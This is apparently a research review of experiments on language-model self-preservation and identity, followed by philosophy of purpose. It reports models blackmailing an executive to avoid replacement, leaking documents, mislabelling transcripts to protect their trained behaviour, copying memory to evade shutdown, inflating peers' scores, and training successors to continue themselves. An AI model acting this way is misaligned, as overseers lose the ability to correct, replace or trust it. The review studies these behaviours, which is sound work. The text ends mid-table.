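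Aversion to irreversible loss could explain part of what looks like concern for the agent's own fate. The variant with the largest effect replaces permanent decommissioning, where no copy or backup remains, with a mode in which the agent keeps its configuration and data. This improves the agent's fate, but it also removes the irreversible loss. The stated reasons don't settle the matter. The category for the agent's own fate includes its data and training as well as its continuation, so an agent that objected to losing data would count as worried about itself.

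Caution could also explain the results of the knowledge test, where the weights are deleted in one version and nothing is lost in the other. It can't explain the transcripts, because a monitoring probe destroys nothing.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying both whether a deletion is permanent and whether its target is the agent or a tool. Suppose that making the deletion permanent raises resistance from 10% to 30% when the target is a tool, and from 10% to 50% when it is the agent. Caution would account for 20 points of each increase, and the additional 20 points in the agent's case would depend on the agent being the target. If permanence raised both rates equally, caution alone would explain the increase. None of SurvAIval's four pairs makes this comparison.

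### A threat of replacement and a conflict of goals

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) varied whether the agent faced a threat separately from whether its goal conflicted with the company's. Each of 16 models managed a fictional company's email. In the blackmail scenario from the previous section, an executive plans to wipe the agent later that day, and the emails show that the executive is hiding an affair. In some versions, the agent also has a goal, such as serving American interests, that the company is abandoning.

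Anthropic used another scenario to study a conflict of goals without a threat. In it, the agent could leak confidential documents to a rival company that shared the agent's goal. The company guaranteed that it would not replace or restrict the agent, and leaking the documents would not have given the agent more influence there. The table gives rates for six of the models, with 100 runs in each condition.

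| Model | Blackmail, with a threat and a goal conflict | Blackmail, with a threat only | Leaking, with a goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67% | 6% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |

GPT-4.1 behaved almost exactly as the instrumental view predicts. It used blackmail when replacement would defeat its goal, but never when the replacement shared its priorities and performed better. By contrast, removing the goal conflict made only a small difference to Claude Opus 4's behavior. With neither a threat of replacement nor a goal conflict, no model used blackmail, and there was only one leak.

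The 86% for Claude Opus 4 is this study's strongest evidence for a self term, but it has two weaknesses. Some models expressed doubt about the replacement's priorities, which would give them a task-related reason to resist. Also, nobody ran a version in which the company was about to wipe something else, such as its payroll software or an unrelated AI system, so we don't know whether a threat to another system would also have been enough to produce blackmail. In SurvAIval's cost cut, it made no clear difference which system was under threat.

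The scenario was also extremely artificial. Anthropic revised it repeatedly to make two Claude models, one of them Opus 4, more likely to misbehave, and closed off the harmless alternatives. It acknowledges that presenting the affair and the shutdown together may have prompted models to use the affair to try to prevent the shutdown, just as readers expect a prominent detail in a story to matter later.

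Models may have suspected as much. In a further 500 runs, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test or a real deployment. The model used blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was a test. Suspicion therefore seems to have reduced the behaviour here. However, the same model produced both the conclusion and the blackmail in the same run, so it may have concluded that the situation was real only because a threatened character in a thriller would think so.

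*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment that suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in a test. The model's rate of blackmail rose from zero to about 7%, so its suspicion of being tested had been preventing some blackmail, though not much.

In SurvAIval, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 27B labeled at least 95% of episodes as tests in their reasoning, yet still showed self-preservation in 29% and 48% of them, respectively. When Zhang and colleagues told agents that they were in an evaluation, the rate fell only from 68% to 60%. Suspicion of being tested is therefore unlikely to produce most of the resistance.

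According to Chin, Anthropic has since reduced Claude's rate of blackmail in this scenario from 65% to 19% by training on examples of safety principles and on fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems, and more recent Claude models are at or close to zero. If the blackmail came partly from stories in which computers fight for their lives, stories about better-behaved computers may have counteracted them. But the same training may also have led the models to give more weight to ethics, which would reduce blackmail whatever its cause.

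### Protecting a way of behaving

The follow-up study by Lynch and colleagues includes an experiment with a much better control than the blackmail scenario. Models graded transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as an instruction to help maintain a system for surveilling citizens. The graders only had to label whether Claude had followed the instruction, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". The experiment varied how the label would be used.

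When the instructions said that transcripts labelled "non-compliant" would be used to train this behaviour out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 74.4%. When the instructions reversed this, so that the label "compliant" would count against the behaviour, the rates fell to 16.7% and 3.3%. The transcripts were the same and both sets of instructions mentioned training, so the difference must have come from which label would count against the behaviour.

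The graders had nothing to lose as running processes, so if they were preserving anything of their own, it was a disposition in the model series. The instructions named Anthropic's own training pipeline but didn't specify whether the training would affect the grader or another Claude model. Some of Opus 4.8's reasoning referred to "future versions of me", while other reasoning objected to discouraging any AI from refusing harmful requests. Nobody seems to have tested whether graders would also mislabel to protect another company's model, which they would do if they cared about refusals as such but not if they were protecting themselves.

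Models from other companies mislabelled far less often, at 11.1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers had selected transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, so these rates don't show that the other models are more honest graders in general.

One case in the same study looks much more like concern for the agent's own survival. An agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro had instructions to accept shutdown gracefully. When its operator began to wind it down, the agent saved its memory outside the operator's control and later hid a copy. It wrote that it would be "proactive about my own continuity". It tried to preserve its memory, not its running process, so it at least acted as if its memory were what mattered. But Lynch and colleagues were searching for striking failures, and they modelled the scenario on a real incident involving an unusually independent agent.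 A single transcript can show that the behaviour is possible, but not how common it is.

### Protecting colleagues

Some models also resist the shutdown of other models. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, describes experiments by Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues on seven models. The agent had to assess another model's work or manage the files containing its weights, and doing the job faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown. Nobody asked the agent to prevent this, but all seven models protected the other model in some runs by inflating its scores, interfering with its shutdown or moving its weights to safety. Gemini 3 Flash interfered in 99.7% of trials when the records showed that the two had worked well together. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually refused the job openly, calling it unethical.

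The task term can't explain why the agents protected their peers, because they did so by doing their assigned task badly. A self term can't explain it either, at least if "self" means the agent's own process or weights. Potter's team suggested several possible causes, including role-play, imitation of patterns in the training text, and a concept of harm that safety training had made too broad.

Gemini 3 Pro interfered with its own shutdown in 1% of trials when it was alone, and in 31% when it had information that a peer existed. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash's reasoning included the concern that its own shutdown would leave the peer without a partner. So an agent can resist even its own shutdown for another's sake, and an observer who saw only the 31% could easily mistake this for a wish to survive.

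*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, an independent replication, confirmed the general pattern in five models. It also tested whether the agents were showing loyalty specifically to other AI systems. It replaced the peer with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score, and kept the relationship history the same. The four models tested protected humans and AI systems at rates that did not differ significantly.

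The agents protected trusted peers more than uncooperative ones. Caution about irreversible loss alone doesn't explain this, since deleting the weights is equally final for both. Loyalty to a colleague, or an imitation of it, fits better. The exact rates are less certain than the pattern. Gemini 3 Flash's results in the replication differed from the published ones by more than 20 percentage points, and the original team also got different results when it reran that model.

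### Dying in a simulated world

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put agents in a world modeled on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of simple creatures that gather food on a grid. Agents use energy at every step, and those that run out die and disappear. They can collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill another agent and take what it has. The agents are given these rules but no instruction to survive.

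In the harshest test, two agents stood side by side with little energy and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and the two Gemini models in half, while Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83.3%. In another test, agents had to fetch treasure. GPT-4o always complied when the path was safe, but in only a third of trials when it led through deadly poison. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time.

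Masumori and Ikegami interpret these results as evidence of survival instincts that models pick up from human writing. I think the results support much less than that. All the percentages for attacks and compliance are multiples of a sixth, which suggests about six trials per condition, so 83.3% may mean five trials out of six. The treasure test also doesn't separate wanting to survive from wanting to complete the task, since an agent that expects to die on the way has no reason to expect to bring back any treasure.

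It is also unclear whose survival is at stake. When the figure on the grid dies, the model's weights don't change. The figure's memory covers only the last three steps, so little memory is lost. An agent that keeps the figure alive may be doing what any competent player would do, or continuing a story about hunger the way such stories usually go.

Adding one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game cut GPT-4o's attack rate from 83.3% to 16.7%. Masumori and Ikegami take this as a sign that the original attacks weren't mere game-playing. But the sentence changed nothing about the energy, the rules or the danger, so it shouldn't have had much effect on a settled concern for survival. It could easily have changed the kind of story the model was continuing, from one about a desperate survivor who would attack to one about a friendly player who wouldn't. Gemini 2.5 Pro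 attacked in half the trials with or without the sentence, so role-play may not explain every model's behavior, although six trials are too few to tell us much either way.

### Swapping the roles

One way to test whether agents defend whatever character the text assigns them is to give the same model both sides of a dispute. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, did this with 23 models and 1,000 invented decisions about software upgrades. In each, a company is considering replacing its AI system with one that has slightly better test scores. The model advises the company twice, once as the current system and once as the proposed replacement.

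Suppose the candidate scores two points higher than the old system. A model is consistent if it recommends the upgrade in both roles, or if it rejects the upgrade in both because two points is too small a gain. The measure counts only the cases in which the model recommends keeping the old system when it plays the old system and switching when it plays the candidate. This happened in more than 40% of decisions for 13 of the 23 models. The rate was 77.7% for a version of Grok 4, 61.3% for GPT-5.2 and 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When playing the old system, models raised the costs and risks of switching, which they dismissed when playing the candidate.

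This is good evidence that the assigned role affects the advice, but a candidate that argues for its own installation isn't avoiding shutdown, since it isn't running yet. A model that simply argued for whichever side it was on would score 100% without valuing anyone's survival. To see which role distorted the advice more, Migliarini and colleagues also asked each model for a neutral opinion. The candidate's advice consistently matched that opinion, but in the models with the highest rates, the advice of the system in use often didn't, so most of the inconsistency came from resisting replacement.

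Even this doesn't exclude role-play, because a character under threat may defend itself more than one applying for a job. More reasoning also reduced the inconsistency, and turning off Qwen3-8B's reasoning raised its rate from 41.6% to 85.6%. If models were working out that replacement would frustrate their goals, we might expect more reasoning to make them resist more, so the result looks more like a quick habit of favouring themselves. Models that reason more may also recognise that they are being tested.

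A low rate doesn't prove good judgement either. In a version with real products and their published scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly any rival, including weaker ones. It may have been deferring to the proposal, and if so, any small weight it gave to its own fate could have gone unnoticed.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was more selective, accepting replacement by Gemini 3 Pro in 89% of trials but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, although Claude had the stronger scores. In the invented scenarios, describing the candidate as a fine-tuned version of the old system cut the rate of resistance from 76.6% to 67.9% in one version of Qwen3-30B, and from 33.2% to 16.7% in a version that reasons before answering. The second drop is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because that model's rate varied by about 15 points between runs. Migliarini and colleagues conclude that models resist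 less when they can regard the successor as a continuation of themselves. But a fine-tuned version is also likely to fit a company's existing software and behave as its users expect, and these are ordinary reasons to approve an upgrade. To separate these explanations, experimenters would have to keep the successor the same and change only what the model takes itself to be.

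## Whether changing what a model takes itself to be changes what it resists

Hao and Ho changed only what open models take themselves to be, by training them to give different answers about what "I" refers to. They then put the same proposals to all the models. If a self-concept had no effect on resistance, the models should all have resisted the same things.

### Five answers to the question "What are you?"

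The five self-concepts identify "I" with the weights, the running process, the model series, the goal or the preferences. For each one, Hao and Ho produced 1,200 short exchanges in which the model answers a user's questions about identity. In the weights version, the model is one particular set of trained numbers, anything that runs those numbers is the same individual, and it ends when no copy exists. In the process version, it ends when its process stops. The answers express no preferences, intentions or value judgements and claim no experiences, and a separate model, Claude Opus 5, checked that every answer met these conditions. Hao and Ho then trained a separate copy of each of five models (gpt-oss, Muse, Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma) on each self-concept, which produced 25 variants.

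In the main test, a model checking records for a service receives a proposal to delete every copy of its weights and install new ones, restart its process, retire its series, or replace its goal or preferences, depending on the version. The message also states that both arrangements meet the team's requirements and that the operator leaves the decision to the model. This brings both the task term in the decision inequality and the weight on permitting the change close to zero, so even a small self term should have an effect.

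Hao and Ho report that models became more likely to reject proposals to end whatever they had learned to call "I". The increase was 45 percentage points for the weights, 52 for the process, 27 for the series, 8 for the goal and 24 for the preferences. Resistance to the other proposals fell in 14 of 20 comparisons.

The paper describes these figures as changes from the untrained models, but the rates it reports for each model don't support this. The table averages those rates over the five models.

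| What the proposal would end | Rejection by untrained models | By models that identify with it | By models that identify with something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 53% | 71% | 24% |
| Process | 29% | 62% | 7% |
| Series | 39% | 82% | 58% |
| Goal | 69% | 69% | 62% |
| Preferences | 97% | 91% | 67% |

Compared with the untrained models, the changes are +18, +32, +43, 0 and −6 points. The reported figures are much closer to the gaps between the last two columns. Those gaps are arguably the better measure, because the models in both columns had the same kind of training and differed only in what they learned to call "I". In every row, the models that identify with the thing under threat resist more than the others. But for goals and preferences, identifying with the thing under threat only preserved resistance that training on the other self-concepts weakened.

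At least one model differs from the average. Gemma rejected every restart before it was trained to identify with its process, and 22% afterward. In the other four models, the same training raised the rejection rate from about 12% to about 72%.

A sixth self-concept also fits poorly. It defines "I" as the weights plus the tools and memory the model acts through, and under this definition the model ends when the weights no longer exist. Models with this self-concept should have defended their weights about as strongly as those that identify with the weights alone, but they rejected the deletion only 45% of the time, less often than untrained models. Hao and Ho suggest that the weights matter less when they are one component among several.

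### When a copy remains

Untrained models almost never regarded an identical deployment, with the same weights, memories, goal and preferences, as themselves. After training, models that identified with their weights did so in 70% of answers, compared with 80% for those that identified with their goal, 83% for preferences and 0% for process.

Hao and Ho then proposed to shut the model down, delete its weights and give its work to another deployment. The replacement was either identical to the model or an unrelated system that differed from it in every respect, and both could do the job.

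| What the model identifies with | Approval if the substitute is identical | Approval if it is unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in particular (untrained) | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | 74% | 18% |
| Series | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | 84% | 13% |
| Process | 11% | 5% |

The models that identify with their weights are the clearest case. They refused 74% of the time when every copy of those weights would be deleted, but only 18% of the time when they would be shut down and an identical copy would remain. The current process ends in both cases, so a simple attachment to staying on can't explain the difference.

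An identical substitute also has the same goal and preferences, which might be an ordinary reason to favour it, but this can't explain the gap unless training also made models care more about them. The untrained models had the same information and were slightly more willing to make way for the unrelated system, though most of that difference comes from Muse, which approved the unrelated substitute 93% of the time and the identical one 16%.

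This is the best evidence so far that a self-concept directs resistance. The training exchanges changed what would count as the model's end, without any mention of protecting anything, and the model's decisions changed to match. However, a belief about when one ends is not in itself a reason to avoid ending. That reason must come from elsewhere in the model, perhaps from its earlier training on the writing of people, who mostly want to go on living. The new self-concept seems to have redirected an existing tendency to avoid ending.

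The overall level of resistance fits this interpretation, with one exception. Across the five proposals in the first table, the average rejection rate was 57% in untrained models. It was similar in models that identify with their weights (52%) or preferences (54%), and much lower in those that identify with their series (33%) or goal (37%). Only models that identify with their process resisted more, at 73%. Replacing a model's weights would presumably also end its process, which could explain some of the higher resistance, but not why these models also defended the rest of their series.

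### Copies and successors

More worryingly, Hao and Ho conclude from their remaining experiments that a self-concept can lead a model to spread itself. Untrained models approved a pointless extra copy of themselves 15% of the time, while models whose "I" can exist in several places at once did so 42% to 53% of the time. But the latter models also approved pointless copies of an unrelated system 16% to 29% of the time, compared with zero for untrained models, so some of the increase had nothing to do with the self.

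In another scenario, the model is building its more capable successor. It can train the successor to regard itself as the model's continuation, to obey the old model before the operator, or to take instructions from the operator. Untrained models chose the operator 96% of the time. Models that identify with their series, goal or preferences chose continuation 43% to 48% of the time. Those that identify with their weights or process seldom did, as we would expect, because a successor has different weights and runs in a different process. The scenario leaves the choice to the model and includes no operator instruction against continuation, although Hao and Ho describe choosing continuation as going against the operator's instruction.

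Most models also chose to give their successor extra training in their own self-concept. Even models that identified with their process did this 69% of the time, although no successor could be the same process. They may have been passing on the account of identity they had learned was correct.

Hao and Ho tried to rule this out by letting models choose both what the successor would inherit and whether it would learn to identify with it. Models trained to identify with their series, goal or preferences almost always chose a successor that kept what they identified with. But untrained models did the same with their preferences. Three of the trained models also made similar choices when they configured the successor of an unrelated system, which a wish to continue themselves wouldn't explain. They may have been following a general rule that a successor should carry on what came before.

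### What the untrained models were protecting

The experiment gave untrained models no self-concept, yet they rejected a change of preferences 97% of the time, a change of goal 69% of the time and the deletion of their weights 53% of the time.

The instrumental view can explain the resistance to a new goal, because an agent with a goal has a reason to keep it from being replaced. It can also explain why three of the five models rarely or never objected to a restart, after which a new process would carry on the same work. Resistance to replacing the weights is harder to explain, since the new weights would serve the same goal equally well. Models might object to deleting the old weights out of caution about irreversible loss, or because nobody had given them a reason for the change, just as a sensible administrator might decline an update with no stated benefit.

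The models' other answers suggest that some of these refusals were fairly shallow. When untrained models could carry only three of six things over to a new deployment, they ranked the goal first 59% of the time and preferences first 2% of the time. However, that scenario called them "presentation preferences", which sounds less important.

The untrained models also don't behave as if they had one of the five self-concepts by default. Like models that identify with their process, they deny that an identical deployment is the same individual, but most of them let the process end without much objection. So their stated views about identity don't predict what they resist, whereas in the trained models the two mostly agree.

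### Models that claim to be conscious

In *Consciousness Cluster*, Chua, Betley and colleagues (2026) changed what a model said about its nature instead of what "I" referred to. They trained GPT-4.1, which normally denies being conscious, on 600 examples in which it claims to be conscious and have feelings while still identifying as an AI. They then tested it on 20 preferences that the examples didn't mention.

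The trained model sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down, which the original never did. It also said that it wanted persistent memory and more autonomy, that it objected to people monitoring its reasoning, and that it deserved moral consideration. Some of the largest changes were in its responses about shutdown, deletion of its weights and alterations to its persona. Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1 changed in the same directions after this training, but less. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which say they are unsure whether they are conscious, expressed similar preferences without this training.

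The model's actions changed much less. When a simulated colleague asked for its ideas on a proposal for monitoring AI systems' reasoning, it sometimes openly added clauses to protect the privacy of that reasoning. Chua and colleagues never saw their models subvert a task. The models acted on their new preferences only when explicitly prompted to, and they kept helping even with tasks that they said conflicted with those preferences.

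A model can therefore express dislike of shutdown without trying to prevent it. Training may have raised the self term in the decision inequality, but not above the weight on permitting shutdown, or it may have changed only how the model talks. An experiment in which the model faces an actual shutdown after finishing a task would help distinguish these possibilities.

### First-person reasons and a philosophy of impermanence

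de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to argue for its own continued operation, and varied the reasons it learned to give. Asked whether it wants to keep answering questions, the first-person version replies that it does and that it strongly values continuity. The operational version replies that it is useful to maintain the ability to answer questions, because ending the system would lose context and disrupt projects. Both recommend continuing.

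They tested the models in 36 conversations about shutdown, replacement and similar events, and another model scored each for self-preservation. Training on first-person reasons produced the highest scores. In one conversation, a university help desk was moving accounts to a new system, and the user repeatedly asked the model for a short incident note. The model kept recommending that it stay available during the move. The conversation scored 8 out of 10, although the model neither refused anything nor deceived anyone.

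The result does not clearly show that a personal stake adds to resistance, although the two sets of reasons resemble the self term and the task term. The first-person answers were also more explicit and persistent, and a different model had written the operational ones. The scores covered reasoning as well as actions, so a model could score higher partly because it talked about itself more. De la Fuente and Conmy say that they compared different strengths of argument for continuing, not the presence and absence of reasons. Both sets of answers also taught the model directly to favour continuing, unlike Hao and Ho's identity statements.

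Chloe Li and colleagues (2026) worked in the opposite direction. According to de la Fuente and Conmy, they tried to reduce self-interested misbehaviour by training Qwen3-32B to answer questions from the perspective of a philosophy of impermanence, using reasoning and replies written by Claude. They measured misbehaviour as the average rate of harmful action in two scenarios, one where the model could cause a person's death and one where it could take protected material out of a system. The rate was 40% to 46% without this training and about 10% with it.

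The training also lowered the model's score on a set of difficult science questions from 70% to 46%, partly because it often never reached an answer. A less capable model might misbehave less because it fails to carry out a plan. de la Fuente and Conmy largely ruled this out by mixing the philosophical examples with ordinary questions that Qwen had answered itself. The science score returned to 69% and the misbehaviour rate was only 4%. When they gave the model ordinary training *after* the philosophical examples, misbehaviour rose to 41%, about where it had started. An extra stage of training on documents about the philosophy made the change last longer.

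These results suggest that a different outlook on endings can reduce harmful behaviour, but the scenarios didn't test whether the model would accept shutdown. The results also don't isolate the effect of the idea of impermanence, since Claude's answers may have conveyed other values too. When Qwen wrote the philosophical answers itself, the rate was 12%.

### From choices on paper to actions

In Hao and Ho's experiments, the models made each choice by answering a single message. They had no tools and could not have prevented a deletion, so rejecting one was closer to voting against it than to avoiding shutdown.

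*DelegationBench* (2026) tested whether models ask the user before taking a step that might need permission. Every model chose to ask less often when it acted with tools than when it judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of cases when judging, but in only 4.2% when given the same scenarios as tasks. Even so, a model was more likely to go ahead in scenarios where it judged that going ahead was best. By analogy, what models say in the identity experiments might indicate which things they would protect, but not how often they would act to protect them.

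Other agents did what they said they would do more reliably. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), three models promised to comply with their instructions and then broke the promise under pressure in only 2.9% to 6.2% of runs. But they made the promise in every run, so it couldn't be used to predict which runs would break it. A model's statement about shutdown helps predict its behavior only if models that make different statements also behave differently.

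### A character who says "I am my weights"

Training a model on plain statements about identity could change its behaviour by changing the character it plays. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop the newer role-play account, in which later training shapes a particular assistant persona. They treat each new example as evidence about what that persona is like. They cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model only on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German.

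On this account, a model that learns to say "I end when these weights no longer exist" also learns to prefer avoiding that end, because most characters in its training text who speak of their own end would prefer to avoid it. Marks and colleagues note that comfort with being turned off is rare in fiction, and they recommend adding characters who have it to the training data. The account would explain where the missing motive to avoid shutdown comes from. It would also explain why Chua and colleagues found much stronger effects when they told GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious than when they trained it to say it was.

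Role-play in this sense is compatible with the idea that a self-concept directs resistance, because the character's self-concept directs it and would be just as effective if the character had tools. Role-play is an alternative to the stronger claim that the model has a self of its own to protect, such as Yoshizawa and Kanai's functional self, whose memories and commitments guide its choices.

A cruder form of role-play, in which a dramatic situation prompts a dramatic response, is less likely here. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) concludes from two earlier studies that dramatic scenarios can't distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler patterns that they trigger. But the proposals about record-checking are as undramatic as ordinary office messages, and they were the same for every self-concept.

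### Side effects of fine-tuning

Training a model on almost anything can change what it says about shutdown. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched for ordinary-looking training sets that change a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. They designed only eight of the 64 sets they examined closely to increase resistance to shutdown, but 67% of the 64 made a small model more likely to give answers that resisted it. They suspect that the original model tends to refuse questions about shutdown or answer with a disclaimer, and that almost any further training makes it more likely to engage with them.

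This could account for part of the change in GPT-4.1, which initially denied having feelings. Chua and colleagues reduced the risk by also training control models, including one that claimed to be a toaster. Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba used a different kind of control in *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), which didn't test shutdown behaviour. They rewarded one copy of each model for humanlike answers about feelings and survival and another for the opposite, so that comparing the two would largely cancel out the general effects of training.

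The problem also affects the comparison with untrained models in the identity experiments. Untrained gpt-oss reached a decision about deleting its weights in only 9 of 64 attempts and otherwise mostly declined to answer. But a general loss of disclaimers can't explain why a variant with one self-concept protects its weights while a variant with another, given the same amount of training, protects its series. Hao and Ho trained each variant only once, though, and didn't test whether the effects would last through further training.

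### Whether ordinary agents need a self-concept to resist

These experiments show that a new self-concept can be enough to change a trained model's choices, but they don't show that ordinary models resist shutdown because of a self-concept. That resistance could have other causes.

There is good evidence that some resistance doesn't depend on a self. In Zhang and colleagues' cost-cutting scenario, agents bent the rule at least as often to protect an ordinary tool as to protect themselves, and none of those protecting the tool mentioned their own fate. Across all the scenarios, agents gave the welfare of other people as their main reason in 19% of the episodes with self-preservation, and the task in another 30%.

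To test whether a self-concept is necessary, researchers would have to remove or change it in a model that already resists, and see whether the resistance goes away. Some of Hao and Ho's results come close to this. Models without identity training rejected the deletion of their weights 53% of the time, but those that learned to identify with their series did so only 5% of the time. Perhaps the models had treated the weights as part of themselves until they learned the new self-concept. But any training on short, calm answers might have had a similar effect, and Hao and Ho did not train a comparison group on equally plain statements about something other than identity.

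*When Personas Become Self-Relevant* (2026), a small project by one researcher, trained one copy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to be detached from its persona and another not to preserve itself. It then measured how far threats such as shutdown shifted each copy's internal activity in a direction associated with attachment to the persona. Training for detachment reduced the shift, but training against self-preservation reduced it more. Changing how a model relates to its persona may therefore be one way to weaken its reaction to a threat, but not the only or best way.

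In *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, Davaripour (2026) intervened in a very small ordinary model while it was answering, without retraining it. The intervention tried to shift the model's answers towards accepting shutdown, whether of its own process or another. It changed only four answers, all of them about the model's own shutdown. The model might represent its own shutdown differently from that of another process, but four answers are far too few to tell.

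A better test would give the maths task to the variants Hao and Ho trained, with tools and a real shutdown of the process. If the shutdown came after the last problem, only the models that identify with their process should try to prevent it. If it came in the middle, interference by the other variants would show that an unfinished task is enough to make an agent resist shutdown, even one that doesn't regard the shutdown as its own end.

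## Whether the goal must be the agent's own

An agent that resists shutdown to finish a list of maths problems is working towards a goal a user gave it. Some philosophers of biology would say that it therefore has no goal of its own, and that any likeness to an animal fighting for its life is superficial.

Nicholson (2013) sets out the distinction behind this view in *Organisms*. A machine has *extrinsic* purpose, because it works towards an end that its maker or user chose. An organism has *intrinsic* purpose, because it acts on its own behalf to maintain its own organisation. In an example Nicholson borrows from Peter McLaughlin, an elephant's heart pumps blood for the ultimate benefit of the elephant itself, whereas the pump in an air conditioner helps the air conditioner to work, which benefits whoever bought it. Nicholson sees a sign of the difference in what happens when they stop working,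 since a machine still exists when it is switched off but an organism has to keep working in order to exist. An agent's weights also still exist when the agent is switched off.

Nicholson doesn't exclude systems just because they are artificial. If biologists built a living cell from scratch, it would have intrinsic purpose despite having makers. A system can also have its own purpose while serving somebody else's. Farmers use cows for milk, but the cows still keep themselves alive. So we can't conclude that an agent has no other goal just because a user gave it one.

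### The mimicry argument

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that no current AI system has a goal of its own:

1. A true agent sets its own goals.
2. Organisms can do this because they manufacture themselves. Their first goal is to stay alive, and nobody gave it to them.
3. An algorithm doesn't manufacture itself. People provide its instructions, its data, its target and the computer it runs on.
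4. An algorithm therefore only ever acts on somebody else's behalf. It mimics agency, and has no drive of its own towards self-preservation.

Jaeger supports the third step by comparing a cell with a computer. A cell's genes help to produce the enzymes that read the genes, so its "software" makes its "hardware". Engineers design computers to keep the two separate, so anyone can store a program, erase it and reload it without affecting how well it runs. Jaeger accepts that programs can emulate self-production, but doubts that such a simulation could capture everything a living system does.

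Jaeger's conclusion about ownership follows from Jaeger's definition of an agent, but the further conclusion that AI is extremely unlikely to act autonomously against people's wishes does not. An agent can get in its operator's way while pursuing a goal the operator gave it. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, some agents cancelled a scheduled job, and others promised to take a step and never took it.

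The word "mimicry" also suggests that the behaviour is a sham. Nicholson describes a mechanical duck that the engineer Jacques de Vaucanson built in the 18th century. It appeared to eat grain and excrete the remains, and it influenced physiologists' debates about digestion. An inspection after Vaucanson's death revealed that the droppings didn't come from the grain, and that somebody had loaded them before each performance. Nicholson uses the duck to show that very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

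We can also detect a sham like the duck's by changing the input. The duck would presumably have produced the same droppings after a meal of gravel. But when Google DeepMind moved the shutdown to after the maths task, the agents stopped avoiding it. Their behaviour depended on whether there was still work to do, as we would expect if they were pursuing the goal of finishing it. So they weren't merely acting as if they had a reason to stay on, though they may lack an organism's reason.

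### How biologists came to model organisms on machines

Jaeger and Nicholson are reacting against a long tradition of treating organisms as machines. Nahas traces the part of this history that concerns purpose. Aristotle and Kant compared organisms with artefacts because both have an intricate order that matter seems unlikely to produce by itself. But they thought the comparison did not extend to intrinsic purpose. Kant noted that no artefact grows, repairs itself and reproduces.

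In the early 20th century, philosophers and psychologists at Harvard, including Edwin Holt and Ralph Barton Perry, tried to make purpose scientifically respectable by defining it in terms of observable behaviour. The same definition could then apply to an animal and a thermostat. Norbert Wiener, who knew Holt and Perry from his time as a graduate student at Harvard, co-wrote a 1943 essay on feedback that defines purpose in a similar way.

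The biologist Colin Pittendrigh, who acknowledged the influence of that essay, introduced the term "teleonomy" into biology in 1958. According to *Goal attributions in biology*, he wanted to separate an objective notion of goal-directedness from discredited ideas, such as evolution following a plan. Ernst Mayr then redefined the term using a concept from computing. For him, a process is teleonomic if a program controls it, and an organism's program is in its genes.

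Nahas objects that these "artefact models" leave out the agent who has the purpose. A knife is for cutting only because somebody wants to cut things. If all purposes were borrowed in this way, there would be nobody to borrow them from, so the purposes of machines can't explain those of organisms. Mayr's genetic program has the same problem, because programs have authors, and natural selection is an author only metaphorically.

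Hans Jonas illustrates the objection with a ship. If a pilot steers it, the purpose of the voyage is the pilot's or, if the pilot was only following orders, that of whoever gave them. If an automatic device takes over, the cybernetic account implies that the purpose belongs to the device and the ship together, which Jonas thinks is a mistake.

This is a strong objection to the claim that all purpose could be extrinsic. Defenders of the etiological view would reply that selection can produce purposes without an author, but Nahas thinks this eliminates purpose instead of explaining it. The objection is much weaker against explanations of what a particular machine does, since the ship may follow the same course with either kind of pilot. It also applies in reverse to people who credit language models with a survival instinct, because they are modelling an artefact on an organism and need to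 show that the two are also alike in what the behaviour is for.

### Three theories and four cases

The three biological theories differ on whose goal a system pursues. In the table, the gridworld agent is the ordinary coin collector that learns to press a button to make the game longer, and the language-model agent is one that interferes with shutdown during the maths task.

| Case | Question | Cybernetic view (feedback) | Etiological view (selected effects) | Organisational view (closure of constraints) |
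|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Is there a goal? | yes, a set temperature | only a function, controlling temperature | only an extrinsic one |
| | Whose is it? | the device's | its makers' and users' | its user's |
| | Is survival part of it? | no | no | no |
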